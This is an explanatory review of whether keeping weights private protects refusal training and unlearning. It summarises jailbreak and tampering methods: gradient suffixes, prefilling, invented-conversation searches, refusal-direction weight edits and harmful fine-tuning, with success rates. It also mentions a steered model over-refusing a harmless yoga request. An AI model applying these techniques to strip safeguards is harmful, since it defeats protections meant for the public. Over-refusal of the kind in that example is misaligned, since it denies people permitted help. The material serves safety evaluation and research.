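# Whether restricting access to model weights protects safety fine-tuning

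## Safety fine-tuning, model weights and levels of access

Some developers publish an AI model as a file that anyone can download and run. Others keep the file on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Companies have commercial reasons to keep the file, but also a safety reason, since users without it cannot easily undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. How well this protection works depends partly on the training and partly on what an attacker can do without the file.

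The file contains the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. A large language model has billions of them, and they start out as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the model text, computes how badly the model predicted it (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough of these shifts, the weights together encode grammar, chemistry, programming and manners, with no separate set of weights for rules.

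Safety fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training, using examples that push the model to refuse harmful requests or to lose an unwanted ability. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that models trained on large amounts of internet text can pick up knowledge of how to carry out illegal acts, and that developers then try to remove the harmful knowledge. The correction is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so every copy of the weights includes it, and anyone able to train them again can try to undo it.

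In refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model on the pairs. The training data usually also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not start refusing everything. This procedure does not require the model to forget the answers it withholds. The same procedure can also train a model to comply with harmful requests. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, gathered nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with them.

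Unlearning has the more ambitious goal of removing the knowledge itself, typically biology that could help someone make a weapon. The trainer uses one body of text for the model to forget and another for it to retain, and tries to ruin performance on the first without affecting the second. Che and colleagues scored methods on both aims. A perfect 1.0 would mean that the model does no better than random guessing on the hazardous subject and as well as before on everything else, while the original model scores 0. But a low test score on the hazardous subject doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model that has merely stopped producing it can give the same wrong answers. It takes an attack on the model to find out whether the knowledge is still there.

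Concept erasure is the counterpart for image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. The trainer picks a concept, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a real person's face, and adjusts the weights so that a description naming it produces either an unrelated picture or the one the model would have drawn if the description had left the concept out. Other pictures should not change. A model may pass a simple test even if the training only broke the link between certain words and certain pictures, so here too testers have to attack the model to learn whether it can still draw the concept.

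### The ladder of access

Casper and colleagues describe access to AI models using terms from software testing, which classify tests by how much of a program the tester can see. Black-box (query-only) access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box (partial) access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. White-box (weight) access covers the whole system, including the weights.

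| Access | What the user has | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only (black-box) | A chat window or programming interface | Write prompts by hand, search for them by trial and error, or bring in attacks built on other models |
| Partial (grey-box) | Queries plus extras, such as token probabilities or a fine-tuning service | All of that, guided by the extras; with a fine-tuning service, change the weights at arm's length |
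| Weight (white-box) | The weights themselves | All of that, plus computing gradients and changing the model without supervision |

The middle level of access ranges from token probabilities to fine-tuning services. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Some providers return these probabilities with the answer, and an attacker can use them to tell whether a failed attempt came close. A fine-tuning service gives the customer much more access. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer then queries the result without seeing the weights. Casper and colleagues give this its own category, "de facto white-box", which they describe as a very light shade of grey, since the user can run processes on the weights indirectly but cannot copy them. Partial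 access seems the better label for a commercial service, because the provider still holds the weights and can refuse a training job.

The level of access to a model does not determine which protections are in place. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside testers. Even black-box testing, as the paper describes it, can include queries to a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, with the filters switched off. A member of the public with the same kind of interface gets a much more guarded system.

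Who gets each level of access also matters. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, draw up a grid that pairs styles of access (chat, sampling interface, fine-tuning interface, download) with groups of users, from governments to the general public. They want developers to assess each pairing by experiment, and criticize companies for mostly making these decisions ad hoc. They urge special caution over downloads because a company can't recall a file the way it can close an account.

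### What the weights add

An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that bypass its safety fine-tuning, and can also change the model itself. Neither is possible through a plain query interface. Keeping the weights secret blocks these two kinds of attack to different degrees.

A gradient gives, for each number that goes into a calculation, the rate at which the result would change if that number changed slightly. Let $L(x, \theta)$ be a loss that is low when the model gives the forbidden answer, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the weights. Ordinary training holds the examples fixed and uses $\partial L / \partial \theta$ to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead use $\partial L / \partial x$ to adjust the input, leaving the weights unchanged. Computing either gradient exactly requires the weights.

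This works very well with images, because the attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that helps. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, so attackers use the gradient to shortlist promising substitutions and then test them. Casper and colleagues note that the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and that neither a human writer nor a blind search would be likely to find them. They also acknowledge that some query-only methods, including prompts written by people, are competitive against language models. A prompt found using gradients is still an input attack, and it leaves the model itself unchanged.

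Keeping a model's weights secret only partly prevents attackers from using gradients. An attacker can use gradients from an open model to develop a prompt, then try it on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Other attackers estimate the closed model's gradients without access to its weights, by sending many slightly different queries and comparing the outputs, but this is slow and imprecise.

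Tampering attacks change the model rather than its input. Che and colleagues ran six. Two disturbed the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The other four altered the weights, by deleting some of them or by further fine-tuning, in one case on harmless text. These attacks needed less computation than the best input attacks, and fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps.

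Tampering affects only the copy of a model that is retrained, whereas a prompt can work on more than one model. Retraining a copy of Llama leaves the closed models on other companies' servers unchanged. To tamper with a closed model, an attacker needs its weights or a provider willing to do the training. If keeping weights private protects safety fine-tuning at all, it protects mainly against tampering.

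### Why weight access is never the weaker position

A person who holds the weights can also type prompts into the model. Every query-only attack is therefore open to the weight holder, along with others that are not open to anyone else. If $Q$ is the set of query-only attacks, $W$ the set available with the weights, and $s(a)$ the success of attack $a$ on the same model, then $Q$ lies inside $W$ and

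$$\max_{a \in W} s(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in Q} s(a).$$

The inequality applies to the model without filters. It assumes that the weight holder has the hardware to run the model and at least as much time as someone without the weights. Filters on a hosted service widen the difference, because the weight holder does not have to install them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) apply this reasoning to image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They are suspicious of any defence that query-only attacks break more easily than gradient attacks do, because it has probably scrambled the gradients without removing the weakness. Of nine defences from one 2018 conference whose inventors claimed they would withstand an attacker with full access, seven relied on scrambled gradients. New attacks designed to work around the scrambling broke six of the seven completely and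 the other one in part.

The inequality compares the best attacks at each level of access, and an individual attack that uses the model's internals can easily do worse than one that only queries the model. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on the small open model Qwen3-8B in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of prompt attacks. The strongest attack that needed the internals succeeded on 78% of harmful requests, while the strongest query-only attack succeeded on 97%. This doesn't give outsiders an advantage, because someone with the weights can run the query-only attack too.

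An attacker with the weights can therefore get at least as much out of the model as an outsider can, but we still need to measure how much more, and what it would cost the outsider to close the gap. There may be no gap if a simple prompt already gets everything out of the model. Even a large gap may matter little if an outsider can close it with a few thousand queries or a small fine-tuning bill. A protection benefits most from private weights when tampering with the weights is easy, prompting achieves little, and outsiders have no affordable way to close the gap.

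### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure attacks on refusal training by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack. A tester attacks the model with each of $n$ requests, and a judge, now usually another language model, marks each response 1 for harmful or 0 for not. The rate is the average mark. People quote it as a property of the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

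Much of the trouble comes from the number of attempts. If a single attempt works with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts, which is how many responses Huang and colleagues' attack drew for each request. Their attack kept the most promising response, while the older attack they compared it with got only one. They reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for the older one on a Llama 2 model. In their own test on another Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues used no attack technique and asked the same 160 questions 50 times each. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

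The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts sophisticated attackers' success rate at about half when they have 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance. Attackers learn as they go, so their chance of success probably rises with each attempt, but a provider that cuts off an account after two suspicious requests still faces a lower risk than one that lets the attempts continue.

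Judges make mistakes, and their error rates vary. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe models, at $\alpha = 0.5$, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%. For the second model, those shares are 76% and 16%, which gives a measured rate of 46%. Hong and colleagues found a much bigger effect with real outputs. They had the same judge mark saved answers twice, varying only the text that described the request. When shown the attacker's rewritten prompt, the judge labeled 83% to 94% of the answers harmful, depending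 on the batch. When shown the original request, it labeled 3% to 18% of them harmful.

Measured attack success also depends on less obvious features of the attack and the model. Some attacks use a second language model to write the prompts, and when Hong and colleagues changed only that helper model, success against Qwen3-8B rose from 27% to 61%. A weak model can look safe because it fails to understand the request. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of plain requests but to only 25%, on average, of disguised ones, and in a number of cases like this the model had failed to decode the disguise. The choice of requests can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political" test prompts from an earlier study and found that only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was supposed to test.

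The measure is still of some use, but comparing a query-only rate from one paper with a tampering rate from another reveals very little about the gap between the two kinds of attack. The comparison needs the same model, requests and judge for both, with the budgets stated. Even then, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, as Che and colleagues stress for tests that rely on inputs alone.

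The recovered share, the fraction of the lost ability that an attack restores, is a more natural measure for unlearning and other methods that remove abilities. Suppose a model scored 80% on a test before unlearning, 30% after unlearning and 70% after an attack. The attack recovered 40 of the 50 lost points, a recovered share of 80%.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made what became the standard case for keeping weights private as a safety measure. Until then, the debate had mostly been about which models, code and findings a laboratory should publish. Shevlane observed that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an interface, with rules about what they could build on it.

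Under the proposal, the developer must manage two kinds of controls. Use controls limit who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the system or making their own version of it, through reverse engineering or by training a new model on the old one's outputs. Use controls do little on their own, because a user who can retrain the model can remove the limits.

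Holding back part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model in full, and the rest could not generate any text. Shevlane concludes that know-how of this kind has no "sweet spot" at which the recipient knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. The provider of a hosted service can draw finer distinctions by vetting customers, capping the number of queries, watching for abuse, and withdrawing an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Structured access is possible in principle for software on the user's own machine, but Shevlane calls that an uphill struggle.

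One objection to restricting access to model weights is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the servers. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it. That is a fair point about open release, but it does little to answer the objection while the companies still write the rules themselves.

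### Protections inside the weights and around them

Some of Shevlane's use controls, such as refusal training, unlearning and concept erasure, are built into the weights. Others operate outside the weights, such as account checks, query limits, monitoring and safety classifiers (separate models that screen inputs and outputs). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model behind two interfaces, show how much a developer can vary the external controls without changing the weights.

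Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so a downloaded copy will keep refusing until someone modifies it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to do this, but it is concerned about the few who are highly motivated. They can tamper with their copy in private, try as often as they like, and then share the altered version with people who could not have made it themselves.

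External safeguards, such as classifiers that check prompts and answers, stay on the server unless the developer includes them in the download. Even then, the recipient decides whether to run them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable. On a hosted model, a classifier still works against a prompt that defeats the refusal training, provided it recognises the prompt or the answer as harmful. Its effectiveness depends on how well the developer built it and whether all traffic passes through it. The provider can also fix it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

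## Refusal training attacked by prompt and by weight change

Refusal training leaves the withheld answers in the model, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. Someone who has the weights can do that with a few steps of further training, or with a single edit to the weights and no training. Two findings from 2024 help explain why such small changes are enough.

### The first few words of a reply

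Each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When they sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To see how far into a reply the training reached, they compared safety-trained models with the base models underneath them. Both versions received the same harmful request $x$ and the same partly written harmful answer $y$. At each position $k$ in the answer, the researchers measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were:

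$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a model's probability distribution over possible next tokens, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before token $k$, and $D_k$ is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. $D_k$ was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

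Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse with base models, which have no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and Google's Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers began each reply with a short apology and refusal, those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can produce good test scores just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

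The usual training methods do little to stop a model from continuing a harmful reply once it has begun. People who write example answers don't start a harmful reply and then break it off. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model itself produces, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

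An attacker can also bypass a refusal by writing the first words of the model's reply, a method called prefilling. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Anyone running a model on their own machine can prefill its replies. On a hosted model, the interface has to allow it, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic's interface for Claude did. A provider can remove that feature without retraining the model.

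Fine-tuning exploits the same weakness. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions changed most at the start of the reply.

One proposed defense trains models on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn back to a refusal, which often made them more robust to prefilling and similar attacks. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), signs of harmfulness in a model's activations become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, even while the model keeps writing it, and a developer can use them to bring back the refusal at any point. This check operates while the model is running, though, so people running their own copy can leave it out. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow.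 Its method has the model write an assessment and a decision before it answers, which spreads the effect of the training over the whole assessment.

### A direction for refusal

The second finding concerns a model's activations. At any layer, those for a single token form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

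$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that one direction in the activations, pointing from "harmless" to "harmful", controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. When the part of the activations along that direction was removed, the models mostly stopped refusing. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

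A small edit to the weights makes the removal permanent and requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues compared this edit with two attacks that search for a separate prompt for each request. PAIR only needs to query the target model, and it uses a second language model to write and revise prompts. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the target model's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request. The figures below are attack success rates on the same 159 requests. Every column except the last shows results with each model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

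| Model | Plain request | PAIR (queries) | GCG (gradients) | Weight edit | Weight edit, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 58.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 51.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 54.5% | not reported | 78.0% | 79.2% |

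Each row compares the two attacks on the same model, with the same requests and judge, so this is one of the better measurements of what access to the weights adds. On the Qwen models, the weight edit beat PAIR by 21 to 33 percentage points. On the two larger Llama models, it did worse than PAIR until the researchers removed the system prompt, after which it succeeded on more than 60% of requests. Anyone who has the weights can delete the system prompt, whereas a hosted provider can keep it in place. The table does not show PAIR's results without the system prompt, so some of that increase may not be due to the edit.

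Researchers have since found that refusal involves more than a single direction in a model's activations. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews two of these findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found the same year that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of vague requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found distinct directions for them. But pushing the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing a direction left several components of refusal in place.

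The single direction was a simplification, but attacks based on it still work. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, list these attacks alongside ones that delete the few thousand neurons on which a model's refusals mostly depend. As a defense, they switch those neurons off during training, a few at a time and the most important first, so that the model has to learn to refuse using other parts of the network. On four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, this cut the success of some attacks by up to 90%. It also helped against many query-only attacks, which the training had not targeted. They did not try to defend against harmful fine-tuning, which someone with the weights would probably try next if their edit failed.

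### Eleven attacks on nine models

Che and colleagues tested both prompts and tampering on their nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests and had been trained by different methods. One could refuse partway through a harmful reply, which addresses the weakness that Qi and colleagues described. Another produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests. A third had been trained against attacks on its activations, and a fourth against fine-tuning.

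Their 11 attacks were five input attacks and the six tampering attacks already described. Not all of the input attacks work through a query-only interface. GCG and a similar method, AutoPrompt, need gradients, and so need the weights. BEAST chooses tokens using the probabilities the model assigns to them, which requires at least partial access. Of the five, an ordinary user of a hosted model could have used only PAIR and a handwritten prompt.

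The attacks took very different amounts of computation to develop. GCG and AutoPrompt ran text through the model between 2,560 and 25,600 times, and PAIR did so 1,920 times. In Che and colleagues' table, fine-tuning took 1 to 16 of these forward passes and as many backward passes, which compute the gradients. Longer texts take more computation per pass, but differences in length can't explain a gap of two or three orders of magnitude. The handwritten prompt took a person's time to develop but no computation.

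An automatic grader scored how far each model complied with harmful requests before and after each attack. Every safety-trained model was vulnerable to at least some of the attacks. On all nine models except the one trained to comply, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning produced more compliance than the best of the five input attacks.

The comparison was somewhat uneven in tampering's favor, so its win is less clear than it looks. Che and colleagues required each attack to be universal, meaning that one prompt or one change to the model had to work for every request. Fine-tuning loses little under this rule, because a retrained model can answer many kinds of requests. PAIR normally writes a new prompt for each request, so the researchers had to adapt it to find a single string to add to all of them.

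Che and colleagues also tried a stronger input attack, Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn method from Haize Labs. The tampering attacks generally did no better than Cascade. Fine-tuning was therefore the easier way to undo refusal training, but a strong enough multi-turn attack could achieve about as much. All nine models descend from one small model, and nine is too few to show whether a model that resists tampering also resists prompts. Their parallel experiment provided more data, with 65 models that had hazardous biology unlearned.

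More recent query-only attacks also get past refusal training. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes an automated search that invents a conversation leading up to the harmful request, sends it, scores the reply and uses the score to write the next attempt. The search had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful tasks. It got a substantially harmful answer for every task on three open-weight models, and for 90% of tasks on a fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which had refused every task when asked directly.

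With only 10 attempts per task, the search succeeded on 40% of tasks on gpt-oss-120B but on 100% for the small model Qwen3-8B, so a limit on attempts can protect a model that is already fairly robust. The attack worked best when the attacker could make up the model's earlier replies. When the researchers put the same material into one long user message, the average rate of fully detailed harmful answers fell from 90% to 29%. A chat window that keeps its own record of the conversation would force attackers to use this weaker version or to steer a real conversation.

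### Hosted and downloadable models under the same prompts

None of these experiments included the closed models that most people use. Hong and colleagues tested both closed and open-weight models in a study that first appeared in 2025 and was revised in 2026. They tested 11 models with 20 attacks and 100 harmful requests. They accessed six of the models through providers' interfaces, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran the other five themselves. These were all open-weight models, most with six to eight billion weights.

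Sixteen of the attacks needed only queries and worked on every model. Averaged over these attacks, the hosted group gave harmful answers in 26.5% of cases and the open-weight group in 36.8%. The groups already differed before any attack, when the hosted group answered 10.3% of the plain requests harmfully and the open-weight group 36.0%. The difference under attack therefore can't simply be credited to keeping weights private.

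An attack can turn a safe reply into a harmful one. It can also do the opposite, usually because the disguise confuses the model. Hong and colleagues counted both:

| Group | Harmful before attack | Became harmful | Became harmless | Harmful under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hosted models | 10.3% | 20.4% | 4.2% | 26.5% |
| Five open-weight models | 36.0% | 21.2% | 20.3% | 36.8% |

The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups. The 0.8-point gap is within the margin of error, which runs from 2.8 points in the hosted models' favour to 1.3 points against them. The open-weight models had the higher total because they had answered far more of the plain requests.

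The study counts DeepSeek-V3 as a hosted model because the team queried it through an interface, but its developer also publishes the weights. It gave harmful answers in 49.2% of cases on average, more than any model in the open-weight group. Without it, the hosted average would be about 22%. GPT-5.2, another hosted model, averaged 4.7%. Because the hosted models differ from each other by more than 44 points, a 10-point difference between the groups is very weak evidence about the effect of access.

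Hong and colleagues also ran four attacks that need a model's internals, on the five open-weight models only. Their average success rates were 72.2%, 60.9%, 27.8% and 8.2%. The best query-only attack on the same five models, GPTFuzzer, which keeps altering prompts until one works, reached 84.6%. They logged about two calls per request for GPTFuzzer and 166 for the second-best of the four attacks that used internals, although these counts can include calls to helper models.

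The 8.2% figure for GCG is hard to trust because the same models answered 36.0% of the requests harmfully when asked directly, without GCG's added string. Arditi and colleagues measured rates between 28% and 84% for GCG on other models and with other settings. The low figure probably reflects how Hong and colleagues configured the attack more than the limits of gradient-based attacks. All four attacks only search for better prompts. The study did not test fine-tuning or any other change to the weights, so it can't show how much tampering adds beyond prompting.

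### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Hong and colleagues do not attribute the gap between the groups to access, because the hosted models also differ in size, safety training and how their providers run them. The last difference matters a great deal because, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out, providers of hosted models can add defences on top of the model's own training, and usually do. A low score for a hosted model may therefore be due to a filter, while the score for a downloaded model run without one reflects only its training.

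A fair test would give one team a bare query interface to a model and another team the weights of the same model, with the same requests, judge and budget $B$ for computing and attempts. With $Q$ for the query-only attacks, $W$ for those possible with the weights and $s(a)$ for the success of attack $a$, as before, the quantity to measure is

$$\Delta(B) = \max_{a \in W,\; \mathrm{cost}(a) \le B} s(a) \;-\; \max_{a \in Q,\; \mathrm{cost}(a) \le B} s(a).$$

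The testers could then switch the filters on for the query-only team and measure again, to see how much protection comes from keeping the weights private and how much from the filters. Che et al. and Arditi et al. come closest to this test, but only with open-weight models, since outsiders can't run the weight-access half on a closed one. The developer of a closed model could run both halves.

The requests would need to be chosen carefully, because an attack makes no difference when a model already answers the request. A set with many such requests will make every kind of attack look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues picked their requests from a pool of 300 after a pilot with 29 models. Half of those they chose were the requests that the models had most often answered harmfully without any attack, 89.3% of the time on average.

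A fair test would also check the quality of the answers, because a convoluted prompt can get a harmful answer while making the model worse at the task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five ordinary benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Performance fell more on tasks that needed reasoning than on tasks that needed recall. If stronger models continue to lose less, prompts will become a better substitute for access to the weights as models improve.

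### Attacks carried over from open models

In 2023, prompts developed on open models looked like a serious problem for anyone relying on secret weights. The GCG strings were developed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives the success rates from that work as over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

Not everyone could get such results. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GCG worked well on the model used to develop the string and much worse on others. Finding one string also took about 12 hours on two data-centre chips. The refusal direction may explain some of the variation between models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that strings are more likely to work on another model if they push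 the activations further away from that direction. Requests that line up strongly with the direction are harder to get through.

Recent closed models have resisted most attacks carried over from other models, at least in published tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to create attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The attacks succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so they did not test refusal directly.

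Results are similar for attacks that use images. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) developed attack images on an open model with seven billion weights. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of the test requests without an attack image and 26% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes the failure to the difference in size between the models, and its experiments on open models also suggest that images developed on a larger model would work better. Attackers may therefore succeed more often as larger open-weight models appear.

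The GPT-5 result also shows why a transfer rate means little without the rate for plain requests. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, tried them on dozens of other models, including closed ones, and report that some transferred. But the optimisation started from jailbreak prompts written by a model trained for that purpose. Such prompts already succeeded on Qwen2.5-14B 18.3% of the time before any optimisation, according to one of the judges. An unknown part of the success on other models may therefore come from the original wording, which can be produced without gradients.

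Attacks developed on open models transfer to other models less reliably than it seemed in 2023, but they still work on some current systems. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) describes images developed on an open model that get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method searches for images that several models are likely to answer harmfully, even if those images work somewhat less well on the model used for the search.

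For now, attackers may do better to search for working prompts on the closed model itself. In Hong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 refused every plain request and resisted most of the 16 query-only attacks, but GPTFuzzer still got harmful answers to 41.8% of requests within 10 queries each.

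## Unlearning of hazardous biology in small language models

Keeping the weights secret adds protection only if unlearning leaves some knowledge of the subject in the model, because otherwise even a jailbroken copy would have nothing useful to give. In experiments on small models, a short round of fine-tuning usually brings back most of the lost biology knowledge, while prompts bring back much less. Secrecy therefore seems to protect unlearning more than it protects refusal training. But researchers have tried few query-only attacks on unlearning, and those attacks did very well against one unlearning method.

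### A test for hazardous knowledge

Most of these experiments use the test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000 to produce.

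A public test of the most dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues asked about material close to it, such as earlier steps, related topics and components. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and had lawyers help check the set against US export rules. A model that loses this neighbouring knowledge should lose much of the dangerous knowledge too, but the public test doesn't measure that directly.

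Testers take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model has no way to decline. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, since a model may know many facts and still be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

### How the training works

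Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the model's activations when it reads hazardous text. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer of the model during training, and $h_0(x)$ the activations of the original model at the same layer. With $F$ for the text to forget and $R$ for the text to retain, the training minimises

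$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2 .$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the retained text. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers can't extract useful information from them. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were. For biology, the text to forget came from research papers and the text to retain from Wikipedia.

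Representation rerouting also changes activations, but without a fixed target. It trains the model so that its activations for hazardous text are at right angles to the original model's. Among the refusal-trained models that Che and colleagues attacked, the one that produced incoherent text was trained with this method.

ELM (erasure of language memory) changes the model's output instead. The trainer has the model predict the next token of a text twice, once with an introduction that presents the writer as an expert and once with one that presents the writer as a novice. The trainer then lowers the probabilities of tokens that were more likely in the expert version and trains the model to match the adjusted probabilities, so that it writes about the subject like a novice.

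None of these methods locates a fact in the weights and deletes it. RMU changes the weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

The first results were still impressive. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell by only one point. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers off the model's activations, but they did barely better than chance. They then attacked a larger model, Yi-34B, with the gradient-based prompt search GCG. The search got an answer from the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. However, they ran this attack on only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt.

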